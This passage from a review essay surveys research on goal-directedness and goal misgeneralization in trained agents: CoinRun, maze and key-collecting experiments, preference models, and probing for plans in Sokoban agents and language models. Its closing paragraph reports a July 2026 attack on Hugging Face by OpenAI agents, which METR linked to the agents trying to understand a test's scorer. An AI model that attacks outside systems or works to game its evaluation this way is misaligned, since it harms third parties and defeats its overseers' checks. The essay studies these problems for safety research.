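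Adding a second mouse creates a further difficulty. If one mouse sees the other moving away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a bad sense of smell. Each mouse's best move then depends on what it believes about the other's reasoning, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out. Measures designed for one agent in a passive environment don't cover such cases, which matters for AI systems that interact with people and each other.

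Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem either, because two systems can pursue the same goal through completely different internal workings. A mouse might also find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. They cite a study in which mice seemed to represent their progress through a task rather than a particular goal. If that is right, an animal can be goal-directed without the explicit objective that the 2019 definition requires.

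In their own experiment, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because the networks only sorted points into groups and never acted on anything. Rajcic and Søgaard also concede that the type of classifier might explain the result.

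Rajcic and Søgaard's main conclusion, that a score describes the relation between a system and the model someone uses to observe it, seems correct. But a measurement can be relative without being arbitrary. A car's speed is relative too, and people agree on it because they normally measure it against the road. Tests of goal-directedness have no similar convention for choosing goals, features and weights. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using the measures as tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply them only in suitable settings. They propose running agents in realistic simulations and watching for things such as persistence, without assuming any goals. They admit that the simulations would have to anticipate how people will use AI agents.

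### Comparing actions with an internal map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is still no established way to attribute goals reliably. They tested an OpenAI language model, GPT-OSS-20B, in grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model saw the whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time in the smallest grids and 79% in the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

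In one of their tests, the model behaved somewhat like Barnett's key-seeking network. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs without the door, so the key was more of a distraction than a competing goal.

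The researchers then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions, but it was much less accurate about walls. The researchers used its predictions as a rough map of how the model seemed to represent the grid, and checked the model's moves against both this map and the real grid. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map. This suggests that the model often moved toward the goal but represented the grid inaccurately.

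Barnett's commenters wanted to draw this distinction between a wrong goal and a wrong belief, and here at least some evidence beyond behavior supports it, though that evidence is limited. With only four possible moves, an inaccurate map will sometimes agree with a mistaken move by luck. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the single most likely map did. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal improved the maps' predictions, but it also made it easier for a move to count as right. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activity in one layer, at the places where the probe had read the map, its moves didn't change. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, and only at certain points in the text, so they couldn't establish that the model uses the map to choose its moves.

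They had also told the model where to go, so they knew to train the probe to recognize the goal square. Nobody told Barnett's network to collect keys, so a researcher would have to suspect that keys mattered before training a probe to find them.

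## CoinRun and after: what trained agents have shown

Barnett's key-collecting network and lunar lander were thought experiments, so they could not show what training produces. From 2021 onward, researchers trained agents in simple games and then changed the games to see how the agents would behave. These experiments show fairly clearly that an agent can keep its skills and use them for the wrong goal. Whether trained networks also search internally is harder to establish, because researchers have to measure and alter the networks' internal activity, and most of the evidence from such work comes from agents other than the ones in these experiments.

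### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game with computer-generated levels. A character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only thing that earns any. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. They describe the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the revised version of their paper on objective robustness.

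The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still dodged the enemies and got to the end of the level, but they generally ran past the coin. In training, getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward, just as going to the door and going to the red thing did in Hubinger and colleagues' imaginary maze.

Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident, and found that their agents hit the real one somewhat more often. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports a separate training run in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, which let it cover more ground.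 Without the baseline, a reader might take the 59% as evidence that the agent had partly learned to pursue coins.

When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more often, and higher percentages helped further. This fix is easy for a designer who already suspects that the coin's position matters, but it doesn't address features that nobody thought to vary.

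The wrong goal can also persist despite some contrary evidence. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear in a larger area during training. The corner was now only a rough guide to the cheese's location, but the agent kept relying on it until the area was quite large.

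The CoinRun agent might have learned to "go right", but its behavior was equally consistent with "go to the wall". The training method gives the network two outputs, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates the remaining reward. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was in view, and peaked just before the wall. To distinguish between the two possible goals, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

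The agent doesn't use the critic to choose its moves, so the critic isn't a mesa-objective. But it is the part of the network that most resembles a stored measure of value, and anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from it would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. This is a problem for Hubinger and colleagues' plan to check a model's objective before deployment.

### Barnett's game with a trained agent

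Langosco and colleagues also built the game of keys and chests that Barnett had proposed. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test mazes, the trained agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, though only half the keys could be useful. This reduced its return, because the training method gives delayed rewards slightly less weight. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Barnett had predicted roughly this. One likely reason the agent learned this goal is that keys are easier to learn from, because an agent picks up a key more often than it opens a chest and each key makes a reward more likely.

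Occasionally the agent headed for the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many keys it is carrying, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them. That looks more like Barnett's rule of moving toward any key in sight than like a plan to own keys. But an agent that planned its route and mistook the pictures for real keys would do the same thing.

In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, so the agent could match either the shape or the color. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward did not distinguish between the two goals, so a designer who wanted the agent to seek lines would have learned only from the test that it usually followed color.

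### Definitions that leave out search

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization. An agent shows it if it earns little reward in a new environment because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". To make "appears to optimize" precise, they use the comparison of agents and devices from Orseau and colleagues. The agent's reward in the new environment has to be low, and its path has to be more probable, on average, under the agent descriptions than under the device descriptions:

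$$p_{\text{agent}}(\text{path}) > p_{\text{device}}(\text{path}).$$

The researchers tested this on paths in a 20-by-20 grid, where lower scores again mean a better fit. Paths that reliably led to the goal's former location scored 14.1 when treated as an agent's and 30 when treated as a device's. Paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point scored 72 as an agent's and 69 as a device's, which gives them only about a 7% chance of coming from an agent. The definition classifies these clear cases correctly, but the researchers generated the paths from simple rules, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments. For the CoinRun agents, "it appears to go right" is still a judgment based on watching them, supported by the wall experiment.

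The name came from Shah, whose own paper with colleagues at DeepMind followed. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a definition that applies to any learning system. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs if three things hold in the new conditions:

- The model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, which they take to mean that a little further tuning would make it perform well.
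- Its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

They took the idea from the intentional stance and state that the definition "does not require that the model has an internal representation of a goal". The definition is close to the middle level of worry that Shah described in a 2019 comment on Barnett's post, but it adds a condition about capability.

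The twitching robot could qualify under the last clause, since any behavior is consistent with some goal. Shah and colleagues therefore require their examples to involve a non-trivial task on which the model scores nearly as well as possible. This excludes the robot if twitching is a trivial task, but someone still has to decide which tasks are trivial.

In the main example, an agent in a 3D world has to visit colored spheres in an order it doesn't know. During training, an expert bot visits them in the correct order and the agent learns to follow it. Shah and colleagues then substituted a bot that always goes in a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too and collected repeated penalties, although its observations included them. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it just got stuck. Standing still or moving randomly would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the agent did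 worse by following the wrong bot than it usually would have by doing either. This result meets even Barnett's strict wording of malign generalization, which his own key-collecting network did not meet.

In another of their games, an agent collects apples and picks up shields to protect itself from monsters. They trained it in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are nearly always around, and tested it for 200 steps. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. By destroying the monsters, the agent had created conditions it had not met in training, even though nobody had changed the environment. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have the problem.

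A third example shows how broad the definition is. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which the model's replies requested two unknown numbers and then gave the answer to a sum. When they gave it "6 + 2", it replied, "What's 6?" They describe the goal as asking at least one question before answering. This is an odd use of "goal", because copying the pattern in its examples explains the question at least as well.

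Neither definition mentions search or a stored objective. Langosco and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and that their experiments neither demonstrate nor address mesa-optimization. They add that the two might become equivalent under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization. In 2019, Mikulik separated two claims: that an agent's goal can differ from the reward used to select it, and that trained agents are well described as optimizers. The experiments support the first claim, which he cared about more, and leave the second open.

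### Preferences between unfamiliar objects

If training doesn't determine an agent's goal, it would be useful to predict which goal the agent will end up with. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and many then learned to reach a different one. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never encountered, and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

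They first asked whether an agent's choices fit together. The test gives every object a score *s* and assumes that the agent picks object *A* over object *B* with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

A difference of 1 in score means the agent has a 73% chance of picking the higher-scoring object. If a cross scores 1 higher than a ring, and the ring scores 1 higher than a plus sign, the agent should pick the cross over the plus sign 88% of the time. For 108 of the agents, Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. They correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing.

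Shah's construction provides a utility function for any behavior after the fact, but these scores had to predict choices that weren't used to calculate them. That is much closer to Fernandez's rule that a utility function should make a system easier to predict. But the scores don't show how the network chooses. An agent that plans a route to its favorite object would produce them, and so would one whose reflexes pull it more strongly toward crosses than toward rings.

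Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training alone. It gives each color and shape a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until the goal's total value reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version with invented numbers, that level is 4, all values start at 0, and each feature of the goal gains equally.

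| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Red cross is worth | Black cross is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

In the last row, the black cross is already worth 2 when the second stage begins, so training adds only 2 more, shared between "black" and "cross". Red keeps its value although the second goal isn't red, the shared feature, "cross", ends up stronger, and black gains less than it would have alone. In this example, the agent prefers its old goal to its new one. Brown and Young observed all three effects on features in their trained agents. The full model also lets some features gain value faster than others, and lets training on one feature change the value of another. After they fitted it to agents trained in one stage, it successfully predicted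 the preferences of agents trained in two.

These results come from only one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single run for each training sequence. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain little of the variation. Shape usually mattered more than color for these agents, whereas the agent in Langosco and colleagues' maze chose the yellow gem over the line. Predicting a goal from training will probably require knowing a lot about the particular features and the network.

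### Looking for the goal inside a maze-solver

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right five-by-five area. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, so it chooses each move from only the current image of the maze.

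In about 5,000 test mazes, the mouse had to choose at some point between the way to the cheese and the way to the top right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The choice wasn't random, since three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, were enough to predict the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after accounting for the walking distance. An agent that simply compared rewards would consider only the walking distance, because cheese just behind a long wall still takes a long walk to reach.

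Mini and colleagues found that the activity of 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network marked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. To test whether the network uses these 11 channels, they replaced the channels' activity with activity from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

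They could also steer the mouse by setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, in a single channel, to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding place and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect than altering all 11 channels, which suggests that the network tracks cheese in other ways they didn't find.

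An earlier blog post by the team, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes a related experiment. The team recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the difference while the mouse was moving. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese and headed toward the top right. The team also warns against describing the network as having just two goals, cheese and corner, because in some mazes the mouse went to neither.

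Turner, one of the investigators, concluded that the network does not internally represent and optimize a reward function, and he offered to bet on this. He acknowledged that the experiments were only in some tension with the opposite view. Someone replied that an agent can act optimally for a reward function without containing any part labeled "reward", and that this is compatible with the finding that several distances influence the network's choices.

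Turner agreed that you can nearly always find such a function afterwards, but objected that the assumption predicts badly. Countless reward functions match the training reward when the cheese is at the top right and take arbitrary values elsewhere, and most of them wouldn't send the mouse to either the cheese or the corner. Before seeing the results, he had predicted that the mouse would sometimes go to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, because training had reinforced both. The team did write down one simple utility function that might fit, which gives some value to being near the corner on every turn and adds a bonus for cheese. They doubted that it would hold up but thought it deserved a fair test.

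The experiments do not show that this network meets the 2019 definition. The network represents where the cheese is, and that representation affects where the mouse goes, but the cheese's position is a fact about the maze, not a criterion for scoring options. Nobody found candidate routes or a comparison between them. Turner goes further and concludes that no such process exists, but the experiments do not establish this, because Mini and colleagues investigated what the network heads toward, not how it finds a way through the walls.

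### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Clearer evidence of search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in planner or model of how the game works. But its network has layers that run three times before each move, which gives it some extra computation for choosing the move.

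Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They looked for each part separately.

To find plans, they trained probes on the network's activity at every square. The probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square and the direction it would next come from, and whether it would later push a box off the square and the direction of the next such push. They did this far better than similar probes that received only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

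The arrows also changed in a way that resembled a search. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network first formed an obvious route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one, or switched a box to a different target. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the arrows predicted its later behavior with steadily increasing accuracy.

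Finally, they altered the agent's plans. They designed levels with a short and a long solution, then added the pattern for "never" to the network's activity along the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size. The table gives the success rates for changes to each of the network's three layers.

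| Layer | Agent walks the long way | With random patterns | Agent pushes a box the long way | With random patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns sometimes had the same effect, so disturbing the network can be enough to push it off the short route. But the real patterns succeeded much more often, and in the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the plan they read from the network changed along with the behavior. The network therefore seems to use these plans. Arghal and colleagues could not establish as much for the language model whose map of a grid they had decoded.

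Other work on the same type of network supports this. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead and affects what it does. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute, and showed that training rewards this habit. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) cites a 4.7% improvement in the share of puzzles solved when the network receives the first view of the board ten times before it has to act. It traces the plans to individual channels that represent the tendency to move in a given direction, and analyzes how the network's weights extend the plans.

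This agent comes closer to the 2019 definition than the others here. It seems to search, because it forms and revises candidate routes while it runs. The evidence that it evaluates those routes is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which a bad route disappears. Bush and colleagues probed for plans, not for a criterion that the plans have to satisfy. If the agent builds its routes mostly by simple rules for extending a path from one square to the next, its preference for solved puzzles may be spread across the weights. Such a network would fail the definition on Barnett's reading of "explicitly represented", despite its search, but would meet it on a looser reading.

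Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) set a less demanding standard in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. By their definition, a network plans toward internally represented goals if it represents possible outcomes and predictions of which actions lead to them, and consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will lead to outcomes it favors. All of this can be implicit in the weights. The Sokoban agent arguably meets this standard, but there is good evidence only that the maze network represents something its behavior depends on. Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far existing networks of this kind plan toward such goals.

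The Sokoban results are encouraging for Hubinger's side of the dispute, because training produced something very like a search in a game where a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a version of Pac-Man, though they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The experiments don't show the danger Hubinger had in mind, since the plans they uncovered were for solving the puzzle, which is what the designers wanted.

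### Language models

There is some evidence that language models plan ahead too. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it often represented possible rhymes before it began the second line. After a first line ending in "grab it", they found internal activity for "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The intervention shows that the model was using the chosen word to shape the words before it. Because the model represented two candidates, this might count as a very small search, but the experiment didn't identify a stored objective that scored them. A plan for one line of verse is also very different from a goal that a model pursues across situations.

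When agents have caused real trouble, investigators have relied on what the agents did and wrote. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" in a test the agents were taking. METR drew mainly on the agents' messages to each other and on transcripts of their actions and reasoning, so it inferred their motive and did not identify an objective stored inside the models.
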